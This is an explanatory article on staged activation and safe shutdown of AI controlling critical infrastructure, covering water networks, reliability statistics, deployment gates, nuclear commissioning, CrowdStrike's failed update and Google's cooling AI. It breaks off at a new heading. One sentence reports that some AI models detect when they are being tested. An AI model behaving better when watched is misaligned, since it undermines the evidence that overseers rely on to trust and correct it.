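# Staged activation and safe shutdown of AI systems in critical infrastructure

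## What does it mean to halt an AI that runs critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the group of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as power grids, water supply, transport, communications, hospitals and payments. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, use roughly this definition. They add that such systems tolerate little failure, contain a good deal of old equipment and depend on one another in complicated ways. (The letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper common in computer security.)

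Much of this infrastructure consists of machinery that computers monitor and control. Engineers call these computers operational technology, to distinguish them from office computers that handle email and invoices. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, have published joint guidance on using AI in such settings. The guidance follows the US standards body NIST in defining operational technology as programmable devices that detect or cause changes in the physical world, including industrial control systems, fire controls and electronic door locks.

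AI now does part of the work of running critical infrastructure, and some faults in an AI appear only after it has started. Operators therefore tend to give it authority in stages, and they need a way to take that authority back. They can halt the AI or halt the plant, which in this field means whatever process the AI controls, such as a water network, a power grid or a fleet of vehicles. Here, a halt means any act that stops the AI from acting on the plant, whether or not the plant keeps running. A shutdown is broader, and means bringing the AI, the plant or both to a safe condition in a planned order.

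### The control loop

Automatic control has four parts. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a pump motor or a motorised valve, carries out the command. The plant, which is the system being controlled, responds, and the loop repeats. A household thermostat works this way.

K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, a web page from South Korea's state water company, describes the control loop in its AI-run plants in the same order. Sensors on pumps and pipes measure the quantity and quality of the water. The measurements go to the plant's SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control a site. A model trained on about three years of plant data computes control values, and the system switches equipment such as pumps on or off to match.

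Real plants nest these loops. A small, fast controller may hold a pump at a chosen speed, called the setpoint, while a slower controller above it updates the setpoint every few minutes. If the AI only supplies setpoints, the fast loop keeps running after the AI stops, but it holds the pump to an increasingly outdated target. If the AI commands a valve directly, the valve stays where the last command put it unless someone designed it to do otherwise.

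### From advice to direct control

AI systems in critical infrastructure today have varying degrees of control over the machinery, and those with the least only give advice. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's power grid, has to check a large volume of requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* records the start of a pilot that uses large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for this task. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote for CAISO that its staff would keep the final decision and that AI suggestions would "remain advisory". Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the tool, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, that it has since gone into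 daily use. According to him, it processes more than 500 outage requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers still make the final decision.

One level down, the AI adjusts what existing controls do. The closest example is RLTune, a product launched in 2026 at an American water industry conference. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions which ones score well. In WaterWorld's trade-press article *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the founders say the software sits on top of a utility's existing control system and changes chemical doses, pumping curves and blower speeds. Operators can return to manual control at any time. One founder's reason for this is that operators have information the software lacks, such as that a football game is on and demand will jump.

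Direct control is lower still. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a company presentation from October 2025, describes AI that runs all eight stages of water treatment, re-analyses the data every one to five minutes, and sets valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. To dose the chemical that clumps dirt together so that it settles, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types (such as water after heavy rain or during an algal bloom), then predicts a dose and injects it. The presentation lists 43 plants across the country and savings of just under $7 million a year, both K-water's own figures. Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) visited the company's plant at Hwaseong, and AWWA also describes AI running the plant's major treatment processes, including the inlet valves.

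In a comparable case from the energy industry, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. It reports that the plant uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the unwanted gases), though a detailed evaluation is still under way.

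The AI that moves valves in these cases is mostly of a less publicized kind. K-water's models include random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, which are fairly small statistical tools that learn from one company's operating data, while the language models in California only give advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe this division as typical. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. The Korean and Saudi systems are in some tension with that last recommendation, because both companies present the drop in human intervention as a benefit.

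### Why a chatbot can simply be stopped

Switching off a chatbot annoys users and delays some work, but no physical process depends on its answers. A pump controller is different because people go on drinking, washing and flushing after it stops.

An invented example, with numbers chosen for convenience, will illustrate the difference here and in what follows. In a city whose water network has ten districts, an AI sets the pumps and valves. Storage tanks hold about 12 hours of supply at average demand. An older rule-based controller is still in place, and it follows fixed instructions such as "start the second pump when the tank falls below half".

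Measure the stored water, S, in hours of average demand, so that full tanks mean S = 12. Let p be the rate of pumping and d the demand, both as multiples of the average. Then

change in S per hour = p − d.

Suppose S is 9 late one evening, the pumps are running at p = 1.2, and somebody kills the AI program with no other preparation. The pumps keep running at the last commanded rate. Overnight, demand falls to d = 0.5, so the tanks gain 0.7 hours' worth of water every hour and are full after a little over four hours. They then overflow unless another device intervenes.

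Suppose that stopping the AI also stops the pumps, and that this happens at breakfast time, when d = 1.3. Nine hours of supply would then last just under seven. That figure is an average over the city, and a hill district with its own small tank would run dry sooner. Falling pressure also does harm before the taps stop, because firefighters need water pressure and because it keeps dirty groundwater from seeping into leaky pipes.

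Halting a pump controller can leave the pumps in more than one state, so someone has to decide before the halt what the pumps will do next.

The two cases do not correspond neatly to language models and industrial control. Stopping the California tool tonight would not affect any generator, but by morning analysts would have to take over the reviewing it helps with, which Khuhro puts at around 40 hours of analyst time for each day of outages. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An advisory system may therefore be much harder to stop in its third year than in its first month.

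### Four combinations

The AI and the plant can each be running or not, which gives four combinations. Here, the AI counts as running as long as its commands can reach the equipment. It is halted once they cannot, even if its program is still computing on a server.

| AI | Plant | In the invented city | What residents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Runs | The AI sets pumps and valves in all ten districts | Normal service, plus the effects of any fault in the AI |
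| Halted | Runs | The old controller, or staff working by hand, sets the pumps | Water, perhaps at a higher cost or with weaker pressure in places |
| Runs | Halted | The pumps are off and the AI is still sending commands | Water until the tanks empty |
| Halted | Halted | The pumps are off and no commands arrive | Water until the tanks empty, then a longer wait if both must restart |

Most people who talk about turning off a dangerous AI have the second row in mind. It requires a fallback controller that can run the plant and a kill switch that can cut off the AI without also cutting off the pumps. It also helps only when the AI is the problem. If a broken sensor reports that half-empty tanks are full, the fallback controller will read the same false number and make much the same mistake.

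The third row is easy to overlook. It can happen by accident, when a power cut or a protective relay stops the pumps but the AI keeps running with no signal that they have stopped. As tank levels fall, the AI commands more and more pumping, with no effect until the power returns. Every pump may then start at once and send a pressure surge through old pipes. A sudden restart could also injure a maintenance crew working inside a pump. Anyone who stops the pumps therefore needs to deal with the AI too.

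The option in the fourth row is the hardest on residents, but it is sometimes right. If contaminated water has entered the network, pumping spreads it, so no controller, old or new, should be running the pumps.

### Safe states and how long they last

A safe state is a condition in which the plant can remain for a stated time without causing serious harm. People tend to leave out the time limit. A gas processing unit that operators have emptied and depressurised can stay that way for weeks. In the invented city, "all pumps off" is a safe state for perhaps seven to twelve hours, depending on the time of day and how full the tanks are, and then the city runs short of water. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands.

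A design is fail-safe if a fault, or a loss of power or signal, moves the plant to a safe state without anyone acting. On trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. The safe position depends on the device. A valve that feeds chlorine into the water should probably spring shut when it loses its signal, whereas a valve that supplies a hospital should probably stay open. Engineers have to decide this for each valve, and an AI installed later will operate with the settings they chose.

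A design is fail-operational if it keeps delivering the service after a fault, perhaps at a lower level. The city also needs this, because a fail-safe stop is enough for only some hours. Usage of these terms varies. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for "failsafe mechanisms" that return a process to traditional automation or manual control. This is fail-operational behaviour as defined above, because the process continues.

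Availability is the share of time for which the service is delivered:

availability = time working ÷ (time working + time not working).

A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year. In cyber security, however, availability means timely access to information, so a water company could score well on it while the taps are dry. The availability of the AI can also differ from that of the water supply. If the city halts its AI for five days in a year and the old controller keeps the water running, the AI is available 98.6 percent of the time and the water 100 percent. The third row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the AI is fully available but the water is not.

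### The time a halt takes

Halting an AI takes time. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure is detection-to-containment latency, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, a safe fallback or a handover of authority. In that time, staff have to notice an alert, check that it is real, work out what it means, report it to a superior, get a decision, act, and confirm that the action worked. If this took half an hour at a plant on K-water's cycle of one to five minutes, the AI would produce 6 to 30 more sets of control values in the meantime. That may hardly matter for tank levels, which change slowly, but chlorine doses and pipe pressures change faster.

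The survey separates nominal control, where an operator has the authority to override, from effective control, where the override works in time. It recommends "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI may do, what it can connect to and how far the damage can spread, and includes human approval at certain points and a way to roll back changes.

The survey screened 250 sources and kept 226. It coded 157 of these as dealing with new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 40 as dealing with control authority and 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. By its own account, these counts show what people have written about, not how often anything goes wrong. The survey also concerns security and large general-purpose models, so the smaller models that dose chemicals in Korea fall largely outside it. Still, the delays it describes come mostly from people, procedures and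 plants that cannot pause, so there is little reason to expect shorter delays with a smaller model.

Whether a delay is tolerable depends on the plant. The invented city has hours of water in its tanks, so it can tolerate a half-hour halt. A power grid stores very little energy relative to what it carries, and its frequency starts to drift within seconds when supply and demand no longer match. If an AI had direct control of a grid, operators would have no time to hold a meeting about a halt.

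## Why do some faults appear only once the system is running?

Engineers find many of an AI's faults before it controls anything, and finding all of them would be the surest way to avoid an emergency halt. But some faults stay hidden, either because they occur too rarely for any practical test to catch or because nothing in the test triggers them.

### What a flawless test shows

Suppose the engineers of the invented city test their water AI for T hours and it never fails, where a failure means leaving a district short of water or flooding a tank. How often might it still fail in service? If failures arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, then

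probability of no failure in T hours = e^(−λT).

The higher the rate, the less likely a flawless run becomes. A common convention is to rule out any rate at which a run this long would be flawless less than one time in twenty. The limit lies where

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/T.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest likely failure rate of a system that has not yet failed. After T hours without failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/T per hour. A year has 8,766 hours, so a year of testing without failure is still consistent with one failure every 2,922 hours, or about every four months.

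Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with a different method. They use a mathematical representation of complete ignorance about the failure rate to calculate the probability that software that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure. The probability is t₀/(t₀ + t), so under this assumption a program that has just run for a year without failure has an even chance of getting through the next year.

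### One failure in a billion hours

Some targets are far stricter. The best-known, from civil aviation, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 342,000 years.

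Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, worked through the same problem for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

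Testers usually fix faults as they find them, and faults that show up often get fixed early, so the remaining ones are rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in six programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

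Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. If failures were independent and each version failed once in a million runs, two would almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

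A developer's good track record is enough for many purposes, but it adds little to a claim about billions of hours of operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer with n successes in n projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. A company whose previous 43 water plants all met their target would still have a 1 in 45 chance of missing it at the next.

Later work has largely supported these results. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still judged it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a system is in operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. By contrast, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality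 of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because demonstrating reliability by testing is impossible only for extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a test rig running one demand a minute would complete in about three weeks.

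An AI that runs a city's water system falls in between. If the city will accept one serious failure in ten years, it needs evidence from 30 years of operation without a serious failure at one site, or from a little over eight months at 43 sites running the same software. Pooling their records works only if the sites are alike, which is a strong assumption when each has its own pipes, weather and training data.

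### The record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

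A real fleet will probably have a fatal crash at some point, and allowing for this makes the number of miles needed much larger. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving, while Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million.

Waymo, which took over Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. According to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Waymo added 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years, although the fleet is likely to keep growing.

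Evidence on ordinary crashes accumulates much faster because there are more of them. IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower and its rate of injury crashes 81 percent lower. In Austin, its crash rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers cautioned that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study and that they often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a collision.

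It is also unclear whether the miles should be added up at all. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) argues that every software update and every change in the driving environment potentially invalidates earlier experience. Applied strictly, this argument would reset the count every few weeks. That seems too harsh for a small update, but nobody has a good way to decide how much of the old record should carry over.

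Waymo's 271 million miles of data all come from cars that were already driving with no one at the wheel, so none of it was available before the service began.

### Faults that longer tests miss

The rule of three assumes that test conditions match those in service. If they differ, a longer test only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test conditions.

**Live inputs differ from test inputs.** Suppose the city tests its AI by replaying three years of records, none of which includes a severe heat wave. The next summer there is one, and demand stays at 1.6 times the average for a week. Replaying the records for another 100,000 hours would only have repeated the same three years almost four times. The difference can also be mundane, such as a replacement flow meter that reports litres instead of cubic metres. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always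 applies to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no method for converting it to another environment.

**The AI's commands affect the data it receives next.** Suppose the AI lowers the water pressure slightly to save electricity. Taps and leaks then let out less water, so the meters record 3 percent less use. The AI treats this as a fall in demand and plans less pumping for the next day, which lowers the pressure again. At this rate, the flow would be down by about 26 percent after ten days. Replaying old records cannot reveal the problem, and neither can feeding the AI live data while the old controller runs the pumps, because in both tests the AI's commands have no effect on the recorded demand.

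**Other automated systems and people react to the AI.** The city's AI might move most of its pumping to 2 a.m., when electricity is cheapest. If the neighbouring towns' software and a few thousand car chargers do the same, the 2 a.m. price rises and they all move to 3 a.m. together, perhaps overloading a local transformer, even though each program would have passed its own test. Operators who have watched the AI get things right for months check it less often, and residents who notice weak pressure may fill their bathtubs, which adds demand when pressure is already low.

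**Some combinations of problems occur only at full scale.** Suppose each of the ten districts has a problem, such as a burst main or a dead sensor, during 1 percent of hours. A 1,000-hour trial in one district will include about ten such hours, and the AI may handle them all. Once it runs the whole city, two or more districts will have problems at the same time for about 37 hours a year, and three or more for about one hour, which the AI never had to handle in the one-district trial. This calculation treats the districts as independent, which is optimistic because one storm can hit all of them. The districts also share equipment, so even if each refills its tanks sensibly, all ten together can draw more water than the main from the reservoir can carry.

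Some recent general-purpose AI models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in service.

### What engineers can settle beforehand

Simulation solves part of this problem. A simulator replaces the plant with equations, like the tank equation given earlier but with pressures and flows for every pipe. Because the simulated network responds to the AI's commands, it can expose feedback that a replay of records cannot. Engineers can also safely test failures such as three mains bursting at once. However, the results are only as accurate as the equations. The simulator will show the falling-pressure problem if the modeller made water use depend on pressure, but not if the modeller treated demand as fixed, however many times it is run.

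Simulation can also run faster than real time, and Butler and Finelli are less pessimistic about testing in that case. Their calculation assumes that each decision takes a tenth of a second to test. A system that makes one decision an hour would then need about 32 years of testing to reach the aviation target, and one that makes a decision a month would need 16 days. By the same formula, a water AI that decides every five minutes would need about 380 years on one computer, or under five months on a thousand. Slow plants therefore have a real advantage over aircraft. However, something must also judge whether each decision was right, which Butler and Finelli expect to take longer than making it, and the resulting reliability figure would apply only to the simulated city. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend simulation as a supplement to road testing and expect uncertainty to remain.

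A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant that engineers update with live measurements. It can capture details that a generic model leaves out, such as a worn pump or a half-closed valve. Engineers who rely on it assume that a model that matches the plant in normal operation will also match it in abnormal conditions, but normal operation provides little evidence for that.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated plant, so that the computer receives realistic electrical signals and sends real commands. This works well for finding late commands, mismatched units and messages that the equipment misreads. The test must usually run in real time, so the rule of three again limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. It also relies on the simulated signals resembling those of the actual sensors, including when the sensors are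 failing.

Formal verification goes further in one respect, because it uses mathematical proof to cover every input at once. For example, a proof can establish that a small program will block any command from the AI to pump water into a tank whose level reading is above 95 percent, including in combinations of readings and commands that no tester would think of. Littlewood and Strigini see two weaknesses. The proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better tools to make this much less likely. The more serious weakness is that the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real system. If the level sensor sticks at 60 percent, the program will behave exactly as proved and the tank can still overflow. Proving anything comparable about the AI itself is much harder, partly because "runs the network well" is difficult to state as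 a mathematical property.

For this reason, engineers often try to rely less on the complicated part of a system. *Design for Validation* proposes building systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Littlewood and Strigini similarly favour putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. If a simple device reliably prevents overflows, the city no longer needs to show that its AI would never cause one.

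### Claims before and after activation

Before the AI controls any pumps, the city's engineers can prove that a small safety program enforces its limits, provided the sensors are accurate. They can show that the control computer reads its signals correctly and responds in time, and that the AI can handle the droughts and burst mains they thought to simulate. If three months of realistic testing produce no failures, they can also rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above about one failure a month.

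Tests alone cannot show that the AI will fail less than once in ten years. They also cannot show how operators, residents and neighbouring utilities will respond to it, or that the list of simulated emergencies is complete. The city can collect evidence on these points only while the AI is acting on the plant, so it has to decide how many of its ten districts to expose to the AI during that time.

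## How is a system switched on in stages, and what justifies each step?

Staged activation means giving a system more authority or reach step by step, with a test to pass before each step. A gate is the written condition for moving to the next stage. Each new stage makes possible some faults that earlier tests could not trigger, so the operator tries to keep any damage small and easy to undo.

A sensible way to switch on an AI that controls machinery is to test it on a replay of old data, run it silently on live data, let it advise an operator, and then give it control within narrow limits, control of one small area, and finally wider control.

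### From recorded data to live control

In offline replay, engineers feed the AI recorded data and examine the commands it would have given. The AI has no authority, and nothing in the city depends on it. Replay exposes crashes, mismatged units, commands that no pump could carry out, and poor decisions in any emergencies the records contain. It cannot expose problems that would arise in situations missing from the records or from the effects of the AI's own commands. If replay reveals a problem, engineers only need to fix the program and run the records again.

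CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with other government agencies for a total of nine, recommends testing an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware. The AI should move to the live system for further tests only after "sufficient testing" on those systems. The agencies let operators decide how much testing is sufficient.

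The next stage is shadow mode, in which the AI runs on live data and the city records its outputs without acting on them. This stage exposes faults in the data supply, such as a meter that drops out every night during a backup or readings that arrive four minutes late. CISA and its partners favour designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection into it. An AI that receives its data this way cannot operate a pump, even if somebody configures it wrongly. To reverse this stage, the city switches the AI off, and the plant keeps running as before.

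Scoring a shadow run is hard because the old controller is running the plant, so nobody sees what the AI's commands would have done. Engineers can ask an experienced operator to judge the largest disagreements, or try the AI's commands in a simulator. They are not looking for close agreement, since an AI that always agreed with the old controller would be useless. Shadow mode also tests the AI only under conditions that the old controller creates. If the AI would let the tanks fall to 40 percent by evening and refill them on cheap night-time electricity, but the old controller never lets them fall below half, months in shadow mode will not show how the AI handles tanks at that level.

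When the AI starts giving advice, its decisions reach the plant through an operator, who accepts or rejects each one. Its own commands can now cause feedback, including the slow fall in pressure described earlier. Problems can also arise between the AI and the staff, such as correct recommendations that nobody understands. Faults stay hidden if they develop faster than a person can react or if the operator catches them. The city can return to the previous stage by ignoring the advice, as long as the operators still know how to manage without it.

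A clean record at this stage depends on both the AI and the operator. Three thousand hours without a flooded tank may mean that the AI gave good advice, or that an operator rejected the twelve recommendations that would have caused a flood. The city should therefore count a dangerous recommendation as a failure of the AI even if nobody followed it. It also needs to know whether operators are still checking the recommendations, which it can test by occasionally planting a wrong but harmless one and seeing whether anyone objects.

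The AI can first take direct control in one district, where a small separate program, the limiter, blocks any command outside a narrow range, such as a pump speed more than 10 percent away from the old controller's choice. Faults in the direct connection can now appear. A command may arrive twice, or the AI may switch a pump on and off every five minutes until the motor wears out, which no human operator would do. The limiter prevents staff from seeing what the AI would do with more freedom, but its log of blocked commands gives some idea. To go back, staff return the district to the old controller, which has been calculating commands all along.

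The city can then widen the limits to the normal range and let the AI run the same district day and night. Poor long-term planning can appear at this stage because the AI can now fill or empty a tank on its own, but interactions between districts cannot appear while it runs only one. Changing the limits and the area at separate stages makes a new fault easier to trace. A flat district with a large tank is the safest place to start, but success there is weak evidence that the AI can run a hilly district with a small one.

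Extending the system's control exposes the remaining faults, such as those that appear when several districts draw on the same main at once or two emergencies happen on the same night. Returning to the old controller also becomes harder. Staff may be out of practice, the old controller's settings may be out of date, and the tanks may be at levels it never produces.

### Gates for the water network

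The figures in this table are invented, like the city, but a real plan would need figures of this kind.

| Stage | Gate to the next stage | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of three years of records | No crash and no impossible command; acceptable handling of every recorded burst main | Any failure, after which engineers replay everything |
| Shadow mode, all ten districts | Six months; a usable command on time in 99.9 percent of five-minute cycles; staff have reviewed every large disagreement | An untested change to sensors or data feeds |
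| Advice, all ten districts | Three months; no dangerous recommendation in the last 2,000 hours; operators catch the planted errors | A dangerous recommendation |
| Narrow limits, one district, staffed hours only | 500 hours; less than one blocked command a week; three successful practice halts | Three blocked commands in a day |
| Normal limits, same district, day and night | 3,000 hours without a serious fault; a practice halt at peak demand | A serious fault |
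| Three districts, one of them hilly | Another 3,000 hours without a serious fault; a frost and a summer peak since direct control began | A serious fault, or trouble in two districts at once |
| All ten districts | None, but staff repeat the practice halts every year | A serious fault |

Even if the AI passes every gate on the first attempt, reaching all ten districts takes about 20 months, and for most of that time the city pays for an AI that saves it little. There will be pressure to shorten the later stages, so managers should write each stage's gates before it begins and name the person who signs them off. The third column is as important as the second. CISA and its partners likewise tell operators to set thresholds at which a process reverts to a non-AI system.

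### Nuclear reactors and trading algorithms

Nuclear engineers have long raised a new reactor's power in steps, holding it steady at each one. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, in *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), commissioning aims to provide assurance that builders have followed the design and the plant can operate safely. *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the NRC, the American regulator, covers tests before and during fuel loading, at the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at low power and during the climb to full power.

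France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, is a recent example. It had its first chain reaction on 3 September 2024 and first supplied the grid that December, according to ASNR, the French nuclear regulator. The owner, EDF, needed permission to pass 25 percent of full power and had to apply again to pass 80 percent, according to ASNR's *Flamanville EPR*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* dates the first permission to January 2025, but EDF took the reactor offline in February for checks, and it passed 25 percent only in April. The second permission came on 12 December 2025. The reactor reached full power two days later, and EDF planned to keep varying the power for further tests, according to its *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025).

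The climb to full power took 15 months. An earlier schedule had set full power for the summer of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville 3 full power delayed until autumn*. Maintenance accounts for part of the delay, so caution does not explain all of it.

Nuclear engineers also test emergency stops. According to Power Magazine, staff at Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee ran more than 40 tests at various power levels and deliberately tripped (triggered the automatic emergency stop of) both the reactor and the turbine. The practice halts in the city's gates apply the same idea.

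The comparison with AI is imperfect because no theory comparable to reactor physics predicts how a trained model that ran one district well will run ten. The reactor's design stays the same from one plateau to the next, and engineers can use physics to predict what the instruments should read at each power level, then check the measurements against those predictions.

The best-known rule in finance, Article 8 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), requires an investment firm to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it. The limits cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of trading venues it uses. In an explanatory passage, the European Commission (2016) adds that firms should choose cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more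 intensively. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update, and the firm must test in an environment separate from the live one. The United Kingdom kept these provisions after leaving the EU.

Although Article 8 is titled "Controlled deployment of algorithms", it requires caps but not stages. It sets no condition for raising a cap and no minimum time at a low one, so a firm could set generous limits on the first day and still satisfy the article's wording. Its list of limits is still a useful model. The equivalents for the city's AI would be limits on the number of pumps it controls, the size of each change, the number of changes per hour, how far it may run a tank down and the number of districts.

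### Canary releases and the CrowdStrike update

Software companies often send a change to a small share of machines first and watch them for problems. They call this a canary release. If those machines keep working properly, the company extends the change to successively larger groups, called rings. If not, it rolls the change back by restoring the earlier version.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, skipped this step in July 2024. Its software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates on how to recognise new attacks. On 19 July, one of these updates crashed Windows computers and caused a widespread outage, for which the company apologised in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The update contained matching rules written by engineers and did not change the software's AI models, but a new model version can reach a plant in the same way.

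CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between the definition of a new type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the software, which supplied only 20. In the tests and the first releases, the 21st field held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing input. One of the July rules had a specific value in that field, which caused the software to read past the end of its list and crash the computer. A separate checking program had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

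CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and four earlier rules of the same type had worked in production between March and July. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists those successes, along with the company's trust in the checking program, among the reasons for sending out the July update. But none of the four earlier rules had used the 21st field, so they provided no evidence about it.

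A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent a certain kind of notification, so a few dozen machines would have been enough to reveal the fault. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers online with the software was back to about 99 percent of its previous level. Speed matters in security because customers remain exposed to a new attack until the update arrives, but a short delay for a canary release would have done far less harm than the outage.

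CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage, rings and "bake-in time", a period after each step when it collects data before continuing. Customers can also choose where and when they receive these updates.

Canaries work less well against rare faults. If a fault strikes each machine with probability q during the waiting period, the chance that at least one of n canary machines reveals it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

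The CrowdStrike fault affected nearly every machine that received the change. If a fault affects only one machine in 10,000, a canary group of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it. The company would then probably send the change to all its customers, and about 100 in every million machines would fail. The city has only ten districts, so its smallest possible canary group is a tenth of the network, and residents cannot restart their water supply themselves.

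### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Between 2016 and 2018, Google moved an AI from advising on data-centre cooling to controlling it directly. The AI's task was to cool the data centres with less electricity. At first it only made recommendations, which managers could accept or reject, and these saved around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

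The operators asked for more automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said they had learned from the AI's recommendations, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Under direct control, the AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions, and sent its chosen action to the data centre.

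Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked each remaining action against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checked it again on arrival. The AI and the site stayed in constant contact, and monitoring ran continuously. If the AI broke a limit, the system moved automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The older rules stayed available as a backup, and a human could override the AI at any time.

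Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings were 12 percent when direct control began and about 30 percent nine months later. Both figures are below the 40 percent reported for the advisory stage, though the measurements may not be comparable. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

All these results come from Google and cover only the first months. Data Centre Magazine (2026), a trade publication, describes the cooling system as still running, but it repeats the familiar figure of 40 percent savings. The article is weak evidence that direct control lasted, and it does not show how often the safeguards had to act.

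The AI's training data also grew during those nine months, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the additional data for the improvement. This suggests that Google retrained the model along the way, in which case the nine-month safety record covers several versions of it.

### When to stop a trial

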